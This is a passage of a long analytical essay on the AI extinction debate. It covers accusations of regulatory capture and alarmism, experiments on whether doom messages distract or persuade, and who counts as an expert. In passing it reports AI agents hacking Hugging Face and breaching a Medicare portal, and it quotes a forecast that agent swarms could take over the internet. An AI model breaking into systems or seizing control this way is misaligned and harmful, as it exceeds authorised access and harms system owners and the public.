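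The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* gives the argument in most detail. If every leading company slowed down, each could spend less on training without fearing that a more ambitious rival would overtake it. The article compares having evaluators inside every AI company to the rule that made American railways publish their rates. That rule stopped members of a price-fixing group from secretly undercutting one another, and the evaluators would likewise notice if a company cheated on a slowdown.

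The railway comparison describes a real mechanism, but a sincere agreement would need it too. Countries that sign arms-control treaties also want inspectors, because nobody wants to be the only one disarming. A company that fears a dangerous race and a company that wants a cartel will both ask for a rule that binds everyone and for somebody to check compliance, so we can't infer a company's motive from the request.

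Rules that apply only to frontier companies would spare most start-ups, at least until they tried to catch up, which weakens the claim that compliance costs would stifle them. Critics have a stronger case against the choice of evaluators. Amodei named METR, and The American Conservative reports that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. The magazine also reports that Anthropic has since agreed to pay the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years for evaluation. These ties are a good reason to let somebody other than Anthropic choose who inspects it.

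Townhall's columnist also noticed that Amodei's essay never mentions product liability, which would make companies pay for harm that their products cause. A large company can absorb the fixed cost of an audit, but its liability grows with the use of its products. The case for capture would be much stronger if Anthropic welcomed audits and fought liability, but leaving liability out of one essay doesn't show that the company opposes it.

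The cartel argument is also weak when it claims that these companies need protection because they lose money. Anthropic reported a net loss of more than $80 billion for the first half of 2026, but Zvi explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that about $72 billion of this was an accounting charge caused by the rising value of its own shares. He considers the company profitable.

Anyone who discounts Amodei's opinion because of his shares has to apply the same suspicion to the accusers and to the companies that oppose a slowdown. The investor Marc Andreessen has described meetings at which Biden administration officials told him that AI would be a game for two or three big companies working closely with the government (PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026)). If his memory is accurate, some officials did want a protected industry. But he was paraphrasing private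 conversations, and he invests in the kind of company that such a policy would hurt. The Dossier praises Nvidia and Palantir for resisting the slowdown, and both companies make a lot of money from AI.

Critics suspect the kind of alliance that the economist Bruce Yandle called "Bootleggers and Baptists." Both groups support bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists because they disapprove of drinking and the bootleggers because they sell more when the shops are shut. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) complains that Amodei is both preacher and bootlegger.

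### Living off alarm

Donors pay campaigners and safety researchers to work on a danger, so someone who concluded that the danger was small might have to find another job. Weiss-Blatt calls this "Panic-as-a-Business" and cites as examples Eliezer Yudkowsky and Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology. She thinks they are worse than Altman, who at least has a product.

Ng describes a slower process that doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. A person gives a mild warning, gets attention and praise, and then gives a stronger one. After a few rounds, commitment and consistency bias (the wish to stay in line with what one has already said) makes it hard to back down. This probably happens to some people, but Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts fit this pattern badly, since he moved his dates later after AI 2027 made him famous.

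Other critics look for a common funder. Townhall's columnist reports that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, has spent more than $1 billion on AI-safety advocacy. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, adds that Moskovitz's philanthropy helps fund a centre that places journalists in newsrooms, and that a communications firm sought interviews for Coxon. Hiring a publicist shows that somebody wanted people to hear the warning, which would also be true if the warning were sincere.

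The funding also fits poorly with the theory that Anthropic is behind the warnings. Jaan Tallinn, another Anthropic investor, has long funded the institute where Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work. Both men want to ban the superintelligence that Anthropic is trying to build, and if they succeeded, Tallinn's shares would lose much of their value.

Many people who warn about AI own no AI company and don't depend on a campaign for their income. Geoffrey Hinton was in his seventies when he left Google to speak freely. Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement although he expected to lose his shares. Yudkowsky founded his institute in 2000 to build superintelligence and became alarmed about it afterwards. These cases are good evidence of sincerity but weaker evidence that the danger is real, because people also make sacrifices for false beliefs, as some of William Miller's followers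 did when they left their crops in the fields because they expected Christ to return in 1844.

### Helping by accident

The last accusation does not assume a bad motive. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that people who feared superintelligence persuaded ambitious entrepreneurs that it was possible and supremely powerful, and that the entrepreneurs then tried to build it.

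A good deal of history supports him. Peter Thiel, a donor to Yudkowsky's institute, met DeepMind's founder at one of its events and became the company's first investor. In 2015 Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference organised to spread concern about the subject, and within months both had co-founded OpenAI. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI-safety work, directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. In 2021 Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI to found Anthropic. It soon received $500 million from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose head was then effective altruism's second-largest donor. Effective altruists also invited the laboratories to recruit at their conferences.

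Altman seemed to agree. In 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work) and had played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed annoying Yudkowsky, but his statement is still evidence, because he is the founder whom the warnings are supposed to have inspired.

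It is much harder to say how much sooner AI arrived as a result, because nobody has a good way to measure the difference. Google Brain started in 2011 without any help from people who feared extinction, and in 2017 Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. Without the warnings, different companies might have led the field and started a few years later.

Landau-Taylor, at least, was not surprised that AI companies might emerge from the warnings. In 2013 he asked two leading rationalists whether their campaign might speed up the research they feared. He recalls that both thought it plausible and neither seemed very interested. He now expects the same mistake with governments, which he thinks will respond to talk of an all-powerful technology by building it for their armies.

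Landau-Taylor is less convincing about motives than about consequences. He sees no reason to think that society would handle superintelligence better after a delay, and suggests that slowing down makes sense if you plan to take power yourself and need more time. But most people who want a delay want it for technical research on controlling AI. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two of this research could greatly reduce the risk. The research may not succeed, but it is an ordinary reason to want more time.

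In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (April 2026), Marcus similarly argues that people who said AGI was imminent gave AI companies free publicity and helped convince the White House that chatbots were critical to the nation's survival. He links this to Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. When Amodei refused to let the military use his models for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones with no human in the loop, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned to Altman, who signed a weaker contract. Marcus says only that hype was "perhaps in part" why Hegseth was so aggressive, which is sensible, since a defence secretary has other reasons to want AI. Marcus still wants society to work much harder on AI safety.

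Marcus and Landau-Taylor both blame the warnings, but for nearly opposite results. Landau-Taylor thinks they inspired the greatest AI breakthroughs of his lifetime, while Marcus thinks they made companies rich on promises the technology hadn't kept.

Marcus's complaint is close to what Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, named "criti-hype" in 2021, meaning criticism that relies on a seller's claims about a product and helps to spread them. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) gives the example of Senator Jeff Merkley, who worried that governments could use emotion-recognition software to pick out dissidents in public with great accuracy. A law based on that fear might ban the software at protests but let employers use it on job applicants. It would also support the manufacturers' claim that the software can read emotions, despite good evidence that faces don't show them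 reliably. Pointing out that the software doesn't work would protect more people.

Vinsel discussed AI doom in the same terms in an interview for Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*. The term "criti-hype" fits anyone who repeats a company's timeline because the company announced it. It fits the core argument for extinction less well, because that argument concerns future systems and is older than any of the companies. I. J. Good published his version in 1965. Calling a warning criti-hype also assumes that the seller's claims are false. A critic can show this for emotion recognition, but the two sides disagree about whether it is true of superintelligence.

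### When a motive matters

A selfish motive doesn't make a claim false. The large Chicago meatpackers supported federal inspection from 1891 because European governments had restricted American meat and inspection helped the packers regain those markets. *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, in the opinion newsletter Malone News, tells this story as a warning about regulatory capture. It is an equally good warning against judging claims by motive, because much of the meat was disgusting, whatever the packers' reasons for wanting inspection.

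Ng concedes most of this in his Halloween letter. After listing the incentives for alarm, he writes that any particular person's motives are hard to guess and that he prefers to argue about policies on their merits.

Motive matters when the audience has to take someone's word. In his September essay, Amodei described how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in July, which outsiders can check against separate accounts from OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face. He also predicted that a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months. Il Foglio objects that he never explains how he arrived at this. If he was relying on unpublished work at Anthropic, readers can't check it, and his financial interest becomes relevant.

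Some invented numbers show how much difference it can make. Suppose you put the chance of some danger at 10%. A company that profits from alarm would warn you 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it weren't. After its warning, the chance should be

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.6} \approx 14\%$$

Suppose instead that the warning comes from an employee who will lose her job for giving it. She would speak up 50% of the time if the danger were real and 5% of the time if it weren't, perhaps because she had misunderstood something. The same calculation gives 53%. The company's warning is much weaker evidence than hers, but it still raises the estimate slightly. Even if the company would give the same warning whether or not the danger were real, that warning would be no reason to lower the estimate.

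### An extinction warning in a share prospectus

Anthropic is a hard case because it gave investors an extinction warning while asking them for money. Its prospectus leaked in September 2026, about two weeks after Amodei's essay. Some readers had already taken Evan Hubinger's 10% figure for marketing. In November the company raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

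Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Risk factors took up 93 of the 335 pages in its public filing, while SpaceX, which sold shares in June, used 38. But American law requires companies to disclose risks when they sell shares, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* explains, and the finance professor Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common. Still, Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* cites a Reuters report that few companies, if any, had ever suggested their own product could pose an existential risk. Yet after everything Amodei had said in public, Anthropic's lawyers could hardly have left that risk out, so its inclusion is little evidence of anyone's motives.

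The wording is more informative, because a prospectus is an obvious place to emphasise danger if danger attracts investors. Zvi, who read the filing closely and is himself worried about extinction, found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger "quite a lot". The company described the benefits much more boldly, claiming that AI could reshape the economy more profoundly than industrialisation, electricity and the internet did. This counts against the idea that Anthropic uses extinction as advertising. Ng's point about playing the saviour is better supported, because the company also suggested that it was best placed to handle the risk (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*).

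Investors' behaviour doesn't settle the matter. The analyst Trevor Noren argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) that misbehaving models gave small investors every reason to doubt the company's growth. The shares nevertheless closed their first day 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Nobody knows where they would have closed without the warning, and Anthropic's roughly thirteenfold revenue growth in a year was reason enough to buy them.

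The evidence on regulatory capture is more mixed. Zvi reads Anthropic as telling investors that it would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. On the day Anthropic went public, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to make its systems safe and not to bend to business pressure (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Eleven days later he proposed five principles for legislation, including government power to block training and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) repeated a joke that his September essay should have been called "We Must Regulate My Competition".

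The speed limit would hurt Anthropic too. Zvi reports that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to rivals if it fails. But a limit that slows everyone equally also benefits whoever is ahead, because it preserves the existing order. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay is a real sacrifice if the company would otherwise have gone ahead, but outsiders can't check whether it would have. Anthropic also disclosed that safety work got about 6% of its AI research computing power in a sample week in July, which fits poorly with its warnings.

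Reed Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, has spent years weighing corporate claims and concluded in 2025 that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". Liron Shapira agrees that Anthropic's staff are sincere but thinks their sincerity makes matters worse, because a company that worries about safety and builds AI anyway makes building it look acceptable for everyone else. More proof of Amodei's sincerity would not answer that objection. It would help more to see what Anthropic does if it judges a model unsafe while OpenAI and Google are releasing theirs, and it has to explain the delay to its new shareholders.

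## What extinction warnings do to their audiences

Critics say that even sincere extinction warnings can do harm by drawing attention away from the damage AI already does, putting people off the whole subject, and frightening readers who can do little about it. Researchers can test whether warnings have these effects, and a few have tried.

### Why AI-ethics critics take offence

Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo, who study the social effects of AI, argued in *Nature* in 2016, six years before ChatGPT, that fears about AI's future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems in use. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an arts and humanities scholar says the wonderful stories in Nick Bostrom's book make superintelligence easy to talk about but don't make it the greatest risk.

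The complaint that talk of extinction distracts from more immediate problems became much louder after the warnings of 2023. Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging app Signal, said "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" was hijacking attention. Joy Buolamwini, whose Algorithmic Justice League campaigns against biased AI, said that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones diverts money and legislators' time. Nick Clegg also worried that speculative predictions would crowd out nearer problems, though he was then president of global affairs at Meta, which was building its own AI.

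AI-ethics critics often find extinction talk offensive as well as mistaken, because they can name the victims of present harms. In 2019 researchers showed that an algorithm American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care underestimated how ill Black patients were, because it treated past spending as a measure of need. Someone who has worked on such cases for years may well take the claim that the important victims are hypothetical to mean that the real ones don't count for much. Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper about the harms of language models. Geoffrey Hinton got worldwide coverage when he left Google in 2023 to warn about superintelligence, and he told CNN that concerns like hers were not as "existentially serious" as his.

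Scholars who write about the global South make a similar complaint. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accepts that existential risks deserve some attention but objects when people in rich countries treat them as the most important risks while "remaining ignorant of actual suffering". It points to Kenya, where misinformation was a serious problem before chatbots.

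Some people in the AI-safety community resent the other side's concerns in turn. Eliezer Yudkowsky has complained that small modern issues derailed the effort to stop AI from killing everyone. He calls them small compared with the death of all humanity, including everyone biased software has harmed. A critic who thinks extinction is a fantasy will reject that comparison and hear only that he is dismissing these issues.

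### The TESCREAL critique

In 2023 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined "TESCREAL", an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are overlapping movements that hope to enhance human beings, settle space and create minds greater than ours. Longtermism holds that the far-future effects of our actions are among the most important considerations in ethics. Torres, a former longtermist, now considers the whole bundle dangerous.

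DAIR, Gebru's research institute, summarises their argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. They trace the ideals behind the race to build AGI to Anglo-American eugenics, the twentieth-century movement to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They argue that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and class prejudice remain widespread among the people building AGI, whose systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. They also argue that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps these people evade accountability. In this account, extinction warnings come from the ideology that produced the AI companies, so they aren't really a criticism of those companies. Torres describes the futures that effective altruists and accelerationists want as "more or less identical".

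The historical link to eugenics is partly real. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, later became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. But many people who fear superintelligence have never been transhumanists. An idea's history is mainly a reason to check whether a group overlooks certain victims, and that check has to examine what the group does now.

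In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan, a writer sympathetic to effective altruism, grants that the acronym has some use. Yudkowsky wants AI research stopped and Marc Andreessen wants it to go faster, yet both assume that human minds aren't unique and that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan says a medieval peasant would similarly notice how much Republicans and Democrats agree on. But Brennan thinks Torres is wrong to treat everyone who accepts one of the seven beliefs as if they accepted them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to live forever or colonise space.

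Torres's most serious charge is that longtermists could justify almost any sacrifice today, because they would consider the trillions of people never born a worse loss from an AI apocalypse than the deaths of eight billion living people. Brennan answers that most people already care about future generations, since climate policy makes little sense otherwise, and that longtermists treat arguments for atrocity as paradoxes to solve. Brennan also points out that people who fear AI generally expect catastrophe soon. For anyone who thinks AI may kill everyone within thirty years, the people now alive are reason enough to worry. People who don't think so will probably worry more about the climate.

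I think this is the best reply to Torres, because it shows that the two sides could share a moral philosophy and still disagree about AI. Torres and Yudkowsky disagree about almost everything else, but Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is close to the policy Yudkowsky wants.

### Three experiments on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether extinction talk makes people care less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The first ran in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

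In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity. Another group read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant it would be.

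The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim is right, the same headlines should have lowered the ratings for immediate harms, and the table gives the results for those ratings. The p-values are adjusted because the researchers tested 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with that many tests, three or four would look significant at the usual 5% level by luck alone.

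| Experiment | Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | capability | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Second | impact | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Second | likelihood | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Third | capability | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Third | capability | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Third | impact | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
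| Third | likelihood | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, so if anything a frightening headline about extinction made people slightly more worried about everything else. The exception is a fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly misses statistical significance. A repeat of that fall would have supported the critics, but the effect on the same question was slightly positive in the larger third experiment.

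Estimates worked out from the third experiment's published p-values make a fall of more than about 0.2 points on any of the ten-point scales unlikely. Any distraction from reading five headlines is therefore small, although a non-significant result doesn't prove that there is none.

Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if they were picturing the end of humanity. Perhaps some were thinking of a lesser catastrophe, or people rate the impact of anything that sounds bad as high. Either way, the ratings are a poor guide to how people would weigh extinction against a biased hiring system if they had to choose.

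The control group read nothing, so part of the effect may come from reading any alarming news about AI. The experiments also measured opinions after a single short exposure, while people who follow the subject online see such headlines for months. Hoes says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

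### Legislators and funders

The experiments can't show how extinction warnings affect a parliament or a charitable foundation. A committee with limited time has to choose between issues, even if individuals can worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the Zurich result for individuals but leaves open the effects on agenda-setting, funding and regulation. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can obscure documented harms.

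Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, think the warnings have already changed policy. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament in September 2023. A year later, Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who shares Hinton's fears, was chairing a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In California, the Center for AI Safety helped draft SB 1047, which would have required safety tests and made companies liable for catastrophes, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

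These examples show that people who fear extinction gained influence, but not that anyone else lost it. Evidence of a loss would be something like a bias law that stalled because legislators were busy with SB 1047, or a grant for reducing extinction risk that would otherwise have gone to another cause. Bareis and colleagues also credit Andreessen with helping to move the existential-risk agenda to the centre of American policy, which is strange because he campaigns against that agenda.

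Late in 2023 a writer on the EA Forum, who worked in AI governance and admitted to being closer to the safety camp, looked for signs of such losses. That October, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI that covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and Buolamwini called it quite comprehensive. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" had risen since the spring. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year. Whittaker and the linguist Emily Bender, another prominent critic of extinction talk, were gaining Twitter followers faster than before.

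Some of the evidence pointed the other way. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. The writer also used a statistical model of search data to try to separate the effect of extinction talk from general excitement about AI, and most of the effects were indistinguishable from zero. For each standard deviation increase in interest in existential risk, interest in copyright seemed to fall by 0.3 standard deviations, while interest in the Algorithmic Justice League seemed to rise by the same amount.

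All of this is weak evidence, as the writer said. ChatGPT had increased interest in every question about AI, and the critics might have gained even more attention if nobody had mentioned extinction. A few months is also a short time for a foundation to change its priorities. Both camps lost protections they had wanted because Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, not because either camp took them from the other.

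At least one prominent sceptic, Arvind Narayanan of "AI as Normal Technology", has changed his mind about the distraction argument. In 2025 he welcomed the Zurich experiments and said he had been wrong, though he had dropped the argument more than a year earlier. He doesn't think it has held up for policy either, because the ethics and safety camps have often benefited from each other's work while refusing to cooperate.

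The EA Forum writer concluded that the distraction question wasn't very important. A 10% risk of extinction would deserve a lot of attention even if other causes got less as a result, while any attention to a negligible risk would be wasted even if it took nothing away from them. People who disagree about the size of the risk will therefore keep disagreeing about distraction, whatever the search data look like.

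### Which messages people say would move them

Some people who fear extinction have concluded that they should talk about it less. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which warnings about AI would make Americans sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and surveyed 1,063 people in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages.

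Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Inequality, mental health and existential risk did poorly, and existential risk came last overall. It came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth.

The researchers have a stake in the result. They work for the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public about AI. But they also believe AI could cause extinction and say early warnings about it moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want those messages to fail. They plan to mobilise people over jobs and children, then use the resulting audits, safety tests and liability rules against larger dangers too. An AI-ethics critic might find this plan more irritating than being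 ignored, because it treats present harms as a means to somebody else's goal.

The test also measured only people's preferences between messages, which is less than "mobilise" implies. Because people had to choose, some theme had to come last even if all six worked well. The researchers didn't measure anyone's concern before and after, so we can't tell whether an extinction message leaves people unmoved or puts them off. Each theme had only three sentences, so one odd line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real was enough to pull down the whole mental-health score.

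Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why extinction messages might fail. People avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The researchers say they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. The first relies on terror management theory, which predicts that people who think about death will cling harder to their worldview. Many Labs 4, a large replication project, failed to find that effect. The third fits the search data better. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed low for years, while searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025 after the death of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot.

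### An evening at Harvard

A longer argument may affect an audience differently from a one-line message. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought at both points.

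About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and the researchers recorded the midpoint, so only a few people had to cross a boundary to move the median by 20 points. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer.

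Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The researchers suggest that experts may have found some of Kestin's counterarguments more persuasive, such as the idea that models trained on human writing might understand human values better, but two people are far too few to tell whether that is so.

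The audience chose to attend a talk about a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title, so people put off by the title weren't there. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the audience already agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. Some who disliked the talk may also have left without filling in the second survey, which would make the shift look bigger than it was.

The study had no control group, so we can't separate the effect of the arguments from everything else that happened that evening. People may give a different answer because they have had an hour to think or have just applauded the speaker. Kestin and Soares could have dealt with part of this by having a random half of the audience answer before the talk and the other half after. The results would still have applied only to people who come to such talks. Soares was also studying the effect of his own speech, though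 he and Kestin list most of these problems themselves.

The survey shows that some newcomers will raise their estimates after hearing the case in person, and the headlines in the Zurich experiments made the danger seem more plausible. Both findings count against the view that extinction talk always repels people.

### Frightening messages about the climate

Climate campaigners have argued about doom for longer, and their critics often cite one psychological study. *Apocalypse Soon?* (Feinberg and Willer, 2011) reported that dire messages about global warming made some people believe in it less. The proposed explanation was that a catastrophe threatens people's belief that the world is fair and orderly, and denying the catastrophe protects that belief. The study was small, with 97 Berkeley undergraduates in one experiment (Association for Psychological Science, *Dire Messages About Global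 Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*) and 45 people online in the other (Scientific American, *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*).

The result was also narrower than people tend to remember. According to Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021) in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, dire messages increased scepticism among people with a strong belief in a just world when the messages offered no solution, but reduced it when they offered one. Psychologists still disagreed about these effects ten years later.

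Some of the evidence that fear helps has also failed to replicate. A 2018 study of young adults found that a threatening message about climate change made them see more risk and feel more ready to become activists. Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues repeated the study with the same materials and a similar sample in *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, and found neither effect.

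Larger studies suggest that alarm makes little difference to belief. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, researchers told some of the 10,527 participants that scientists agree humans are changing the climate, and told others that scientists also agree it is a crisis. Mentioning the crisis made the message neither more nor less effective. But in a 63-country study published in 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested eleven approaches and found that making people feel negative emotions was the best way to get them to share climate information on social media. So a writer could see a frightening post spread widely and wrongly conclude that it was changing minds.

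Research on climate messaging applies only roughly to AI. Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree on the main facts, and people can see floods and heatwaves for themselves, but warnings of extinction from AI have neither advantage. The research is still a reason to distrust confident claims that doom messages persuade or that they backfire, and a weaker reason to present a possible solution alongside the threat.

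### Distress among readers

Soon after AI 2027 came out, a climate scientist commented that there seemed to be good evidence that such scenarios can harm people's mental health. The scientist suggested that outside experts, including sceptics, should vouch for a scenario before its authors publicise it. One of the authors replied that he sympathised, but his top priority was to work out what the future might look like and say so clearly. About a hundred people had already commented on drafts. He also doubted that approval from sceptics would comfort anyone, since it would only make the story harder to dismiss. He hoped that the ending in which humanity survives had helped.

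The evidence is weaker than the commenter implied. Researchers ran one experiment shortly after the launch of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Participants who were introduced to the idea of such networks saw AI as more of an existential threat than a control group did, and reported more general anxiety about it. Heavy users of AI tools accounted for most of the increase in perceived threat. But a higher score on an anxiety questionnaire doesn't show that people lost sleep, and the participants hadn't read a doom narrative.

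Climate surveys show how much distress can accompany a global threat. In 2021, Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries about climate change. Some 59% were very or extremely worried, and over 45% said their feelings about it affected their daily lives. We can't tell from the survey whether the distress came from the warnings or from the warming itself. The causes are even harder to separate for AI, because anxious people may seek out doom material and may also worry about losing their jobs to AI.

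Nobody seems to know how many readers of doom narratives suffer lasting distress, or whether a hopeful ending or a list of things to do reduces it. Finding out would require randomly assigning people to read different versions and following them for weeks. If the distress proved common, that would be a good reason to write more carefully and tell readers where to find help, but not to give a lower probability than the writer believes, just as a doctor shouldn't make a prognosis sound better because the patient is frightened.

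## Whose judgement counts as expert

Most people can't check an argument about superintelligence for themselves, so they have to decide whose word to take. A speaker's credibility depends on competence, which is whether he is in a position to know, and trustworthiness, which is whether he would honestly report what he knows. Suspicion about motives concerns trustworthiness, but an honest person can still be wrong about AI because he knows too little, and it is unusually hard to tell who knows enough.

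In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, published a joint paper on when to trust it. They concluded that the subject has to be regular enough to learn, and that the expert needs plenty of practice with clear feedback. Chess players and experienced firefighters have both. Nobody has either when predicting human extinction from AI, because nobody has observed a superintelligence, let alone enough of them to learn from mistakes.

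The relevant knowledge is also spread across several fields. Machine-learning researchers know how to train these systems, and security engineers know how intruders escape containment. Whether a clever system would want power is partly a question for psychologists and philosophers, and predicting when any of this might happen is a job for forecasters. An expert in one of these fields can be a beginner in the others. In a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers, the combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When researchers were asked instead when every occupation would be fully automatable, the even-odds date was 2116. The two questions are so similar that the 69-year gap suggests people who build AI have no special skill at predicting when it will reach these milestones.

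Outsiders often rely on the experts they happen to know. The commentator Richard Hanania writes that before he started investigating AI doom, he already knew "two of the smartest anti-doomers alive", Steven Pinker and the economist Robin Hanson, and that talking to them shifted his views quite a bit. A writer with friends at Anthropic might have become more worried about AI doom instead.

### Drawing the boundary

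In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term "boundary-work" for the ways scientists mark off science from everything else, and so decide who may speak for it. One of his examples was John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who competed with clergymen and engineers for public authority and money. Tyndall described science as practical and based on observation when he argued against the clergy, but as pure knowledge sought for its own sake when he argued against the engineers. Both descriptions were fair, but he chose between them according to which rival he wanted to exclude.

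People on every side of the AI debate do this. *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (Greenwood, 2026) asks readers to imagine that America had ignored its "grim-faced" aviation safety experts in sensible khaki trousers and instead paid new graduates and bloggers with creative facial hair to study the danger of superintelligent dogs growing thumbs and flying drones into people. The comparison is funny and has a serious point, since aviation experts have records of real crashes to study. But it assumes that superintelligence is as unlikely as dogs with thumbs, which is what the two sides disagree about.

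Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, favours the judgement of a different profession, security engineers. After an OpenAI agent breached a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurer, he argued that the real danger was mundane and that the laboratories' fixation on "a coming machine god" was making it worse. Security engineers are the right people to explain how the agent got in. But they can only forecast whether the same defences would hold against a much more capable agent, and they have no more experience of such agents than anyone else.

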